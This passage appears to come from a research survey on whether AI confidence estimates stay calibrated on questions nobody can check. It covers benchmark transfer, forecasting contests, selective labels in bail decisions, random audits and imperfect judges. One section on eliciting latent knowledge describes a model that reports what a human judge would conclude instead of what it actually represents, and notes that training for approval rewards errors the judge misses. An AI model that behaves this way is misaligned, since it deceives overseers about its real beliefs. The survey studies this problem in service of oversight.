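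Clusters have a practical advantage for moving confidence to a new task because a program can assign any question to one, even a question that nobody can check. The overseer can then at least see whether that cluster has many labelled answers or hardly any. Groups based on the model's own yes-or-no answers call for more care, because if the model cannot recognise that a question is hard, it will put the question in the wrong group.

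### Transfer between sets of factual questions

In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest kind of transfer. They took ten signals of uncertainty, such as how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words, and trained a small network to convert each into a probability of the model's answer being right. They fitted the network on one set of questions and applied it to another. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, SciQ covers science, and PopQA covers obscure people and things. The table gives the ECE in percentage points for Ministral-3-8B, averaged over the ten signals.

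| Labels used for fitting | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on SciQ | Tested on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw signal) | 27.1 | 33.1 | 35.3 |
| TriviaQA | 9.6 | 13.3 | 26.0 |
| SciQ | 12.6 | 6.5 | 16.7 |
| PopQA | 20.6 | 18.8 | 13.8 |

All six transfers improved on the raw signal, by about 14 points on average, but none did as well as fitting on the test set's own labels. The raw signal is a weak baseline because most of these signals were never meant as probabilities, so simply putting them on a sensible scale helps. Transfer to and from PopQA was worst, which Srey and colleagues attribute to the obscure subjects of PopQA's questions. Difficulty is probably part of the reason, since three other models of similar size get 60% to 71% of TriviaQA right but only 21% to 32% of PopQA.

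When Srey and colleagues corrupted half of the SciQ labels, the network still lowered the ECE on SciQ by 22 points, compared with 27 with clean labels. But the ranking score fell nearly 15 points below that of the raw signal. An overseer who looks only at calibration error could therefore prefer a measure that has become much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

A far more successful transfer comes from *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), which introduces a method called EliCal. The method first samples 20 answers to each of about 560,000 questions and trains a small add-on to the model to predict, from the question alone, how often they will agree with the model's main answer. This stage needs no correct answers. In a second stage, 1,000 labelled questions teach the add-on to predict accuracy instead of agreement. The questions come from five collections.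 The researchers then tested the result on five other collections without further fitting. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Ranking score, original sets | Ranking score, new sets | ECE, original sets | ECE, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Training on 1,000 labels only | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Thermometer | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
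| EliCal | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

EliCal's performance barely dropped on the new sets, and training it on all 560,000 labels would have raised its ranking score there to only 0.86. Thermometer, an existing method that mainly lowers all of a model's confidences, was nearly as well calibrated but much worse at ranking.

This result also conflicts with the difficulty effect. The model got between 32% and 60% of the questions right in the original sets, but only 21% in PopQA and 13% in another new set, MuSiQue. EliCal's ECE was 0.02 on PopQA and 0.08 on MuSiQue, so it evidently lowered its confidence on the harder questions by about the right amount. The add-on uses much more information about each question than a single signal provides, and it had learned from sets that already varied in difficulty. However, all ten sets consist of short-answer factual questions, mostly from Wikipedia.

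The researchers also tried MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam whose format differs from the training questions. EliCal ranked answers better there than a version trained only on labels, even when that version had all 560,000 of them. A confidence cut-off also separated right from wrong answers better with EliCal, but the researchers chose the cut-off using labels for 20% of each test set, which an overseer would not have on an uncheckable task.

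### Training with calibration rewards

EliCal leaves the model's own weights alone. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained the model itself to state accurate confidence. They first tried putting a required level of certainty in the prompt and penalising wrong answers more when that level was high. The model refused about equally often whatever the level. They then had it state a confidence p with each answer and gave it the reward

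2py − p²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest at p = q. The best it can then expect is q², so it also gains by answering correctly more often.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, only on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Three of their tests were competition mathematics, and the fourth, SimpleQA, consists of questions about obscure facts. The calibration error in the table is a smoothed version of the ECE.

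| Test | Accuracy after training | Error before training | Error after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 75.5% | 0.330 | 0.032 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 62.1% | 0.450 | 0.077 |
| BeyondAIME (mathematics) | 39.5% | 0.632 | 0.177 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 5.8% | 0.821 | 0.459 |

This is good evidence that some of the skill transfers. The error fell by 0.36 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.30 to 0.46 on the mathematics tests. The ranking score on SimpleQA also rose from 0.56 to 0.70, although the model had gained no factual knowledge. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can learn calibration separately from knowledge. They note that the small model was about as well calibrated on SimpleQA as the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

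But an error of 0.459 is still very large. If most of it is overconfidence, the model's confidence averaged about 50% when it was right 6% of the time. Its Brier score was 0.341, whereas always stating the overall accuracy of 5.8% would have scored about 0.055. Much of the remaining error seems to come from difficulty. Even within mathematics, the error rises steadily as accuracy falls, and a straight line through the three mathematics tests would predict an error of about 0.31 at 5.8% accuracy. Three points are too few to separate the effects of difficulty and subject precisely, but they suggest that the change of subject contributes less.

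An overseer who chose between two measures of confidence in this experiment by their record on hard mathematics would have picked the one that transferred worse. One measure is the model's stated confidence. The other is the prediction of the critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward during training. On BeyondAIME, the mathematics test, the critic's error was 0.061, about a third of the error for stated confidence. On SimpleQA, the critic's error was 0.665, compared with 0.459 for stated confidence.

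People overseeing long pieces of work would like to know how confident to be in each step. Wu and colleagues also had the model state its confidence in each step, but during training they could label only the final answer. One version multiplied the step confidences to get the confidence in the whole solution, so a ten-step solution with 80% confidence in every step got 11% overall. For a wrong solution, 11% can be about right even though 80% is too high for many of the steps. Using the lowest step confidence as the overall confidence gave better results. On BeyondAIME, with GPT-5 judging the steps, it reduced the error for individual steps from 0.311 to 0.258.

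### Robots on unseen tasks

Robots are a useful comparison because anyone can see whether a robot has put a bowl in the right place. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They trained a probe to read such a model's internal state and raise an alarm before the model fails. They then looked for an alarm threshold that would, with 90% probability, keep the false alarm rate below one chosen limit and the rate of early failure detection above another.

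They tested this in simulation, in 14 runs that each held back some tasks from training and calibration. Some of these tasks were new examples of familiar skills, and others required a skill new to the probe. On familiar tasks, both limits held in every run where the method issued a guarantee. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of those runs, depending on the limit, and the early-detection limit held in 57% to 90%. The existing methods they tested for comparison met the false-alarm limit on unseen tasks in at most 21% of runs.

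This is encouraging, but the comparison somewhat favors the new method. For most limits, it declined to issue a guarantee in four to seven of the 14 runs, whereas at least one of its rivals always chose a threshold. The new method's percentages therefore cover only the runs in which calibration went well. Whether it declines depends on familiar tasks, so it cannot detect when an unseen task is too different. The probe also became less useful on the unseen tasks, where its early-detection score fell from about 68 to between 39 and 47 out of 100.

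Even if both limits held exactly, the reliability of an alarm, or of its absence, would depend on how often the robot fails. Suppose the probe catches 60% of failures and raises a false alarm in 20% of successes. If the robot fails half the time, 75% of alarms are correct, and a third of the attempts without an alarm fail. If it fails 80% of the time on a harder task, 92% of alarms are correct, but two thirds of the attempts without an alarm fail. Whether an overseer relies on the absence of an alarm or accepts answers above a threshold, the guarantee she needs depends on the overall failure rate on the new task.

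### Every test task had answers

Researchers could score all these transfers only because they had the correct answers. The experiments would support a prediction about a similar checkable task, but transfer to an uncheckable task may be different.

The choice of test tasks makes this worse. Researchers choose tasks they can mark easily, so nearly all the answers are a letter, a number, a name or a robot's success at a short task. Uncheckable tasks are more likely to require a long argument or a plan with many parts. Srey and colleagues leave open-ended writing to future work and warn against using their method where there is no clear ground truth, because it could present biased or subjective answers as confident ones.

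The test tasks are new to the calibration method, but many are public, so the language model may have seen the answers in training. Michael and colleagues consider this likely for SciQ, one of the datasets in Srey and colleagues' transfer test. A model cannot have seen the answer to a question that nobody has settled. ffrench-Constant and colleagues kept their questions private so that the answers would not be in training data, and forecasting contests avoid the problem because the events have not yet happened.

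A more informative experiment would order test tasks by how much work they take to check, from school mathematics to questions that take experts months, and measure whether calibration gets worse as that work increases. None of the transfer experiments does this. Khaitan and colleagues come closest. They tested confidence on conjectures that were open at the time, but did not compare them with tasks that are easier to check. Experimenters would have to pay for correct labels on the tasks that are hardest to check, because labels from a weaker model might be wrong in just the cases that matter. Even a clear trend would cover only tasks that somebody managed to check, and the overseer would still have to assume that it continues beyond them.

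## Evidence from questions answered late or only in some cases

In the transfer experiments, the researchers had the answers before the AI stated its confidence. Forecasting is closer to the uncheckable case. When an AI gives a 70% chance that a company will go public by March, nobody can look up the answer yet, but anyone can by April. Courts and lenders learn the outcome only in some cases. They find out what the defendants they released and the borrowers they approved went on to do, but never what the others would have done.

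### Forecasting contests

Researchers often test forecasting on past events that a model's training data did not cover. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that such tests suffer from temporal leakage, in which information from after the supposed forecast date reaches the model. Live contests avoid this leakage.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs such contests between people and bots (AI systems that forecast automatically). In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions that resolved by May, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of those questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots that had done best on the other questions and pooled their forecasts, then pooled the professionals' forecasts in the same way.

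The bot team scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means that the two teams did equally well. A year earlier it had scored −20.03. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that it scored −0.26 the following season, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

The best AI forecasts are now about as accurate as those of skilled people on questions that resolve within months. This does not show that the AI is calibrated, because an accuracy score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. The spring report includes no calibration curve, which would plot stated probabilities against how often the events happened, and the contest is too small to produce a good one. Only 63 of the shared questions were yes-or-no, which is about six for each of ten confidence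 bands. With so few questions, chance alone would typically move the fraction of events that happened in a 70% band by about 19 percentage points.

In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), language models gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win in football matches. For forecasts made 24 hours before a match, the stated probabilities roughly matched the observed frequencies, and the deviations showed no consistent bias. This result is for the average forecast of seven model versions, so an overseer who uses only one version cannot assume it is as well calibrated. The models also rated their overall confidence in each forecast. The favoured outcome occurred in 49.8% of matches in the lowest-rated group of forecasts and 73.1% in the highest-rated group. The ratings were therefore useful for ranking forecasts, though they were not calibrated probabilities.

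Training on forecasts can also improve calibration on other tasks. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small model, OpenForecaster8B, whose calibration gains from training on news questions carried over to SimpleQA and two difficult multiple-choice exams. This is encouraging for an overseer, but like the earlier transfers, it was shown only on questions with known answers.

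Some forecasting tests give the AI help that it would not have on an uncheckable question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate to make the comparison. Part of the test uses questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. *The copier line*, an analysis of the scores, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they had seen and that none demonstrably beat it. Staying close to the price is a good strategy, but it isn't available for uncheckable questions, because a market needs someone who can eventually settle the bets.

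### From months to decades

Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects that Metaculus's questions are all short-term, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. The point is fair, though the company has an interest in making it. An overseer who wants to use a 30-year forecast needs to know whether calibration over months carries over to decades, and language models are too new to have even a ten-year record.

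*LEAP* (2026) compares two ways of getting a forecast from a language model. One asks for the probabilities directly. The other has the model judge how well each piece of evidence fits each possible outcome, then combines the judgements. The direct method was more overconfident, and the difference grew from 13.3 to 23.3 percentage points as the time between the evidence and the outcome increased. A test over short intervals would therefore have understated how much the choice of method matters over longer ones.

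*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) had 28 models forecast quantities such as population and treasury in a simulated world. At the shortest horizon, more capable models forecast better, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between general capability and accuracy. At the longest, the correlation was −0.42. More capable models tended to do worse there, so choosing a model by its general capability would have backfired. The confidence interval for that second correlation, from −0.72 to −0.02, only just excludes zero, and the accuracy measure reflects more than calibration.

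Human forecasts provide longer records. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million resolved prediction-market contracts, with horizons from hours to years, and found that events happened about as often as their market probabilities implied, even in young markets with little information. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the study also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. As with the AI test records discussed earlier, forecasts can be well calibrated over a million contracts but poorly calibrated on the few that matter most.

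*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) covers the longest horizons. It scores forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997 about whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether particular borders would change over the same periods. In the table, the average error is the average forecast minus the share of events that happened, in percentage points.

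| Horizon | Nuclear: happened | Average error | Brier score | Borders: happened | Average error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% | +2 | 0.03 | 10% | −3 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 10% | 0 | 0.05 | 13% | −1 | 0.07 |
| 25 years | 12% | +6 | 0.07 | 23% | −3 | 0.15 |

The average forecasts stayed fairly close to how often the events happened, even at 25 years. But a correct average does not imply calibration, and Tetlock and colleagues report calibration only for all three horizons combined. That combined calibration was nearly perfect, partly because 65% of the forecasts were zero and most of the events did not happen. We cannot tell from these results whether the people who were best calibrated at five years were also best calibrated at 25.

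The record also contains very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. If North Korea had never tested a bomb, the 25-year frequency would have been 7% instead of 12%, and the average overestimate would have been about 11 points instead of 6. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they attribute the predictability they found to easy questions in a calm period.

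Experts remained more accurate than non-experts on one of the two subjects. Nuclear experts had a better Brier score than non-experts at five years (0.02 against 0.03) and at 25 years (0.05 against 0.08). Experts on borders had no advantage at any horizon, and errors grew about 2.5 times as fast over time on border questions as on nuclear ones. An overseer who had seen only the five-year results would have been right to trust the nuclear experts more than the non-experts at 25 years. But this is one case, and it concerns accuracy rather than calibration.

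There is also a simple way for good short-range calibration to fail at long range. Suppose the chance that a country tests a bomb is 10% in every five-year period, whatever happened in the earlier ones. The chance over 25 years is then

1 − (1 − 0.10)⁵ ≈ 41%.

If the risk of an event is constant, a 10% chance over five years implies a 41% chance over 25 years. A forecaster who correctly says 10% for five years but only 20% for 25 years is then 21 points too low. Tetlock and colleagues found that most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their later forecasts by less than constant risk requires. The assumption of constant risk may be wrong for some countries, but the forecasters could not have learned from their five-year scores whether their later forecasts were too low.

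A forecasting record may also not help us choose between long-range forecasts. The nuclear experts gave an 11% chance of nuclear war within 25 years, against 18% for the others, and scored better because no war came. For the next 100 years, the two groups gave nearly the same answer, 40% and 42%, so it makes little difference which group we trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, in which 38 of 172 questions have resolved. Accuracy on those 38 had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. Those estimates may still be well calibrated, but the short-range scores do not help us choose among them.

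The same tournament shows how a strong record can mislead when a subject changes quickly. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then. Across four measures of AI progress, they gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave 24.6%.

Nobody has yet shown, for people or for AI, that calibration over months predicts calibration over decades. Older predictions cannot settle the question. When Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked for lessons in past forecasts of ten years or more, it found that many were too vague to score, that the information needed to check others was missing, and that few forecasters had put a number on their confidence.

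### Selective labels

A court that detains a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have come back for trial if released. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017, because a decision-maker's own choices determine which outcomes anyone observes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the problem arises wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out.

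Confidence can be perfectly calibrated on the observed cases and badly wrong on the rest. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files, but the judge also learns in court which of them have relatives willing to take them in. She releases 600, and 60 of them miss their court date. Of the 400 she detains, 160 would have missed theirs. An AI trained on the files gives every defendant a 10% chance of missing court, which matches the observed outcomes exactly. If the court relies on the AI and releases everyone, 220 of the 1,000 defendants (22%) will miss their date.

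Multicalibration cannot detect this error, because groups defined by the file cannot separate the people the judge released from those she detained. Relative to the file, the difference between these people is concept shift. Without further assumptions, the court can conclude only that between 60 and 460 of the 1,000 would miss their court date.

Lenders have the same difficulty, and *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that applicants use private information too when they decide whether to accept a loan's terms. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that getting a single estimate instead of a range requires covariate shift and overlap to hold between the people with labels and those without. The judge's private information violates the covariate shift condition.

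An AI's record can have this flaw whenever someone chooses which answers to check. If an overseer checks the answers that look suspicious, those answers will tend to be worse than the others, and confidence fitted to them will be too low for the rest. Confidence will probably be too high if she checks the answers that are easiest to check. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process the system is supposed to improve.

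Researchers have found a partial way around this for bail. In many courts, cases reach judges almost at random, and some judges release more people than others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how early bail studies used these differences in a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each get 1,000 comparable defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 90 miss court, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 72 miss court. The AI then picks the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900, and the method treats them as detained. If 40 of those 100 missed court, only 50 of the remaining 800 did, compared with 72 for the strict judge, so the AI does better at the same release rate. All of these outcomes are known because the lenient judge released all 900 people.

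The bail studies used this method and found that algorithms could outperform some judges. But contraction can only test an AI that is at least as strict as the most lenient judge, and it provides no evidence about the 100 defendants whom even that judge detained. For an AI's answers, the equivalent would be to compare overseers who check many answers with those who check few, which would still leave out the answers that none of them checks.

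Another approach is to ask how much the hidden information would have to matter to change the conclusion. In the example, the odds that a released defendant misses court are 1 to 9, or a 10% chance. If the detained defendants' odds are twice as high, about 18% of them would miss court, and the overall rate would be 13%. If their odds are six times as high, 40% of them would miss court, and the overall rate would be 22%. A court that is confident the detained defendants' odds are between one and six times as high can expect an overall rate between 10% and 22%. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) develops a more sophisticated version of this method, starting from more than 150,000 bail judgments. In simulations, where the true effects of different release policies were known, the method estimated them accurately. With real defendants, someone still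 has to judge how strongly the hidden information could affect the odds.

Some researchers fill in missing labels from expert opinion. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) observes that standard corrections fail when some cases have no chance of being labeled, such as when the law makes a defendant ineligible for bail. It proposes learning from cases on which experts consistently agree. If every judge would detain a certain kind of defendant, the method assumes that such defendants would have failed if released. This is reasonable when the experts are right, but if they share a prejudice, the method treats it as ground truth. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in such labels relies on unverifiable assumptions.

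### Random audits

An overseer can avoid most of these assumptions by checking a random sample of the answers that normally go unchecked, if it accepts the losses or work needed to get correct labels. A lender, for example, can approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject and accept the extra defaults. A court can hardly release people it considers dangerous at random. Auditing an AI is often easier, because an expert can check an answer without anyone acting on it.

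If an auditor chooses which answers to check at random, her choice cannot depend on anyone's private information, so the audited answers differ from the others only by chance. Statisticians say that the labels of the unaudited answers are missing completely at random. Testa, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric semi-supervised learning for general targets under distribution shift and decaying overlap*, call this assumption rarely plausible in practice, especially in observational studies. An auditor can make it true by design. She can also check some kinds of answer more often than others, as long as she knows the rates and corrects for them. If she audits one in ten long answers and one in a hundred short ones, she counts each audited long answer as 10 answers and each audited short one as 100.

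Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of audits that is always enough. Let a be the AI's true accuracy on the answers in question, and let â be the fraction correct in m random audits. Then

Pr( |â − a| ≥ t ) ≤ 2e^(−2mt²).

To keep this probability at or below δ, the auditor needs

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

To get an estimate within 0.05 of the truth with 95% confidence, she sets t and δ to 0.05, which makes m equal to ln(40)/0.005, or about 740 audits. If she wants the estimates for 100 groups all to be that accurate at once, she can divide the 5% chance of failure equally among them. Each group then has δ = 0.0005 and needs ln(4,000)/0.005, or about 1,660 audits. Going from one group to 100 little more than doubles the audits per group, and with 10,000 groups each would need about 2,580.

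The total still grows quickly. If the 100 groups do not overlap, the auditor needs about 166,000 audits. At $200 each, that is about $33 million, compared with $148,000 for the single group. Overlapping groups cost less because one audit counts toward every group the answer belongs to. Checking calibration costs more than checking average accuracy because she has to treat each combination of group and confidence band as a separate group, so ten groups with ten bands each make 100.

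These numbers are conservative because Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the accuracy is. If the AI is right about 90% of the time, about 140 audits should be enough for one group, by the usual bell-curve approximation. But a margin of five points is too wide for measuring rare mistakes. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of answers are wrong, the auditor needs 299 audits without an error, and she needs about 30,000 error-free audits to show that fewer than one in 10,000 are wrong.

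The number of audits needed does not depend on how many answers the AI gives, so 740 are enough for a thousand answers or a billion. But they measure only the average across all answers. If one answer in a thousand concerns a dangerous chemical process, there is a 48% chance that a sample of 740 contains no such answer. Testa and colleagues prove that as the labelled share of the data shrinks toward zero, estimates gain precision more slowly than the total amount of data would suggest. Unlabelled answers are easy to collect, but they do not make up for missing audits.

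All of this fails if the sample is not random. Customers who volunteer to have their answers checked may ask different questions from everyone else, and an audit in March does not cover the questions people ask in June. An AI might also take more care with answers it can tell someone will check, so the auditor should draw the sample after the AI has answered.

When experts cannot settle some answers and replace them with easier ones, they hide the uncertainty from those answers, which auditing more of the others cannot reduce. The auditor should therefore keep the unsettled answers in the sample and record them as unsettled.

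Experts cannot answer some questions, however much they spend. They cannot find out today who will win an election in 2060, or whether a detained defendant would have come to court if released. The chance of a label is zero for these answers, so the two-worlds construction applies to them as if there had been no audit. A random audit can still estimate how common such answers are, and therefore how much of the AI's work the overseer's accuracy figures leave out.

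## Using imperfect judges or a second model in place of ground truth

When nobody can establish the correct answer, an overseer can usually still ask a person whether the AI's argument convinces them, or ask a second model for its own confidence. Either opinion may be wrong, and it is useful only to the extent that the overseer knows how often it is wrong and on which questions.

### Calibrated to approval

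Suppose an AI learns its confidence from a judge's verdicts. Training then rewards it for predicting the verdicts, so if it becomes perfectly calibrated on them, its stated confidence is the chance that the judge will approve. Let q be the chance that an answer is right, and suppose the judge approves a fraction a of right answers and a fraction b of wrong ones. Then

approval = a × q + b × (1 − q), so q = (approval − b) / (a − b).

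If the judge approves 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, an 82% approval rate implies an accuracy of (0.82 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30) = 80%. The AI's 82% confidence would then be only two points too high when tested against ground truth on these questions.

On harder questions the judge may miss more errors. If she approves 60% of wrong answers, the same 82% approval rate implies an accuracy of (0.82 − 0.60)/0.35, or about 63%. The AI is still perfectly calibrated on her verdicts in both groups, but on the harder questions its confidence is 19 points too high. If she approves 75% of wrong answers, 82% approval implies an accuracy of 35%, and if she approves 82% of them, all the answers could be wrong.

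On checkable questions, the overseer can measure how often the judge approves right answers and how often it approves wrong ones by showing it answers she has already checked. On uncheckable questions, she doesn't know which of the AI's answers are wrong, so she can't measure how often the judge approves wrong answers. She could insert errors and count how many the judge catches, but these may be easier to spot than the AI's own errors. Training an AI to win the judge's approval probably also makes the judge approve wrong answers more often, because the training rewards errors the judge misses. Debate between models is one attempt to reduce how often this happens.

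### A truthful model and a model of the judge

An AI that has learned from verdicts might still report the truth, but an overseer may be unable to tell whether it does. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI carries out a sequence whose forecast footage looks good to people. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and fool the camera. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form, so people would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

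They could add a component that answers such questions, called the reporter, and train it on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence. Two very different reporters would have the same training error, because they give the same answers in every scene that people understand. A "direct translator" reads the answer off the predictor's own representation of events, while a "human simulator" infers what a person would conclude from the footage. If a thief has tampered with the camera in a way nobody could notice, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

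The same ambiguity affects confidence. Suppose an AI has detected a subtle fault in a program. A translator might assign a 2% probability that the program is correct, while a simulator would assign 60% if engineers approve 60% of programs with faults like this one. On programs that engineers always judge correctly, the two assign the same probabilities, so they have the same calibration record in every group.

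Mistakes in the training labels favour the simulator, because it can reproduce them. Suppose the judge makes predictable mistakes on 1% of the training questions, and both reporters assign probability 1 to every answer they give. Measured against the labels, the translator then has a Brier score of 0.01, while the simulator has a perfect score of 0.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of these observations in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their first theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, any model that earns the highest possible reward under every change of circumstances simulates the evaluator. The second shows that if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a model that simulates the evaluator.

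The second theorem assumes that the training method does not favour any one model over others that do equally well. Real training does, because it has an inductive bias, and Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that translation is more natural to learn. But they found a counterexample to each method they tried for steering training toward the translator, such as penalising slow computation. Even a translator reports only the model's beliefs, so its confidence is calibrated only if those beliefs are.

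More varied training cases could help. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents each case by the strengths of its features and shows that the ambiguity disappears if the cases people understand vary enough in those features, though an overseer would need some reason to think that her cases do. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, including that quality in the input, and then asking the model for an ideal evaluator's judgement. Nobody can supply examples of that judgement on uncheckable questions, so the model has to extrapolate.

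### Correcting for known error rates

An overseer who knows how her labels go wrong can do much better than treat them as correct. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to audit and correct a predictor without a correct label for every answer. A multicalibration audit needs only the average error in each slice, and she can sometimes work that out without knowing which individual answers are right.

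The judge with rates of 95% and 30% is a simple case. Replace each verdict z, which is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, by the corrected label

(z − 0.30) / 0.65.

An approved answer then counts as about 1.08 and a rejected one as about −0.46. These values average exactly 1 over right answers and 0 over wrong ones, so in any large slice their average is close to the fraction of right answers, and the auditor can compare it with the stated confidence. The correction adds noise, so at 82% approval she needs about 2.2 times as many verdicts as correct labels for the same precision, or about 5.2 times as many if the judge approves 60% of wrong answers.

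Futami and Ishida cover this case, in which the auditor has two unlabelled piles of examples with different, known proportions of positives. If 80% of all answers are right, the approved pile would be about 93% right and the rejected pile about 22% right. The two piles must contain the same kinds of right answers and the same kinds of wrong answers, mixed in different proportions. That condition fails if the judge misses more errors on hard questions, because the wrong answers in the approved pile then come disproportionately from hard questions. An auditor who assumes that the judge approves 30% of wrong answers on every kind of question will estimate 80% accuracy on hard questions with 82% approval, and she will accept a stated confidence of 80% that is 17 points too high.

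In another setting, the auditor has some answers that she knows to be right and a large pile with no labels. Suppose she also knows that 60% of all answers are right. One slice contains 20% of the known right answers but only 15% of all answers, and the AI gave each answer in it 90% confidence. The fraction right in the slice is

0.60 × 0.20 / 0.15 = 0.80,

so the confidence is 10 points too high. But if only 45% of all answers are right, the same data give 60% for the slice. The method can show how a known overall accuracy divides among groups, but it cannot supply the overall accuracy, which for uncheckable questions is the number that the overseer lacks. The known right answers must also be a random sample of all the right ones. If they are the ones that were easiest to confirm, the selective labels problem returns.

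The correction algorithm works like the original one for multicalibration, except that it uses the corrected errors and shifts confidences by a small fixed step. For a tolerance ε, it stops after at most about 4/ε² steps with high probability, or about 1,600 steps when ε = 0.05. It can reuse the same data at every step. The number of examples it needs grows as 1/ε⁴ and only logarithmically with the number of groups. Futami and Ishida say this rate matches that of earlier methods that use correct labels.

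Futami and Ishida tested the method on four datasets of records about people, such as incomes and credit defaults, with six kinds of predictor. Every record had a correct label, so they could hide the labels, construct weak ones, and compare the estimated multicalibration error with the true error. The estimates were mostly close in both settings described above. Several were poor in a third setting, where the auditor has only positive examples, each with its exact chance of being positive. Futami and Ishida think this is because those chances came from another model and were inaccurate.

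Correcting predictors with weak labels also often reduced their true calibration error, even when the predictors had learned from correct labels. Predictors that had learned from weak labels started out worse calibrated and had more room to improve. On photographs of faces and on online comments, calibration improved overall and within groups without a large loss of accuracy. However, a simple two-parameter rescaling of all confidences was often as good as the new algorithm. Futami and Ishida name the need for reliable proportions as a main limitation, though in experiments researchers can get them from the hidden labels.

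### Learning from a weaker model

A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than the weaker model. Researchers study this effect, called weak-to-strong generalization, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI that knows more than they do. The researchers have the correct answers, so they can measure how much of the weaker model's error the strong model learns.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a bound for calibration. For yes-or-no outcomes it amounts to

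| ECE of student − ECE of teacher | ≤ √(1 − e^(−d)),

where d is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the teacher always says 80% and the student 85%, d is about 0.009 and the right-hand side is about 0.095. A teacher with an ECE of 0.15 would then have a student with an ECE between about 0.055 and 0.245. As the student comes closer to the teacher, d approaches zero and the student ends up with the teacher's calibration error.

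The bound is too strong as stated. The rain forecaster who made tiny changes to her constant 50% raised her ECE without bands from zero to almost 0.5. If her original forecasts are the teacher's and the changed ones are the student's, d is nearly zero and the bound fails. The bound holds if the two models sort the questions into the same groups by confidence and differ only in the confidence they assign to each group. It is not guaranteed for a student that has learned to distinguish between questions to which its teacher gives the same confidence, which is the hope in weak-to-strong generalization.

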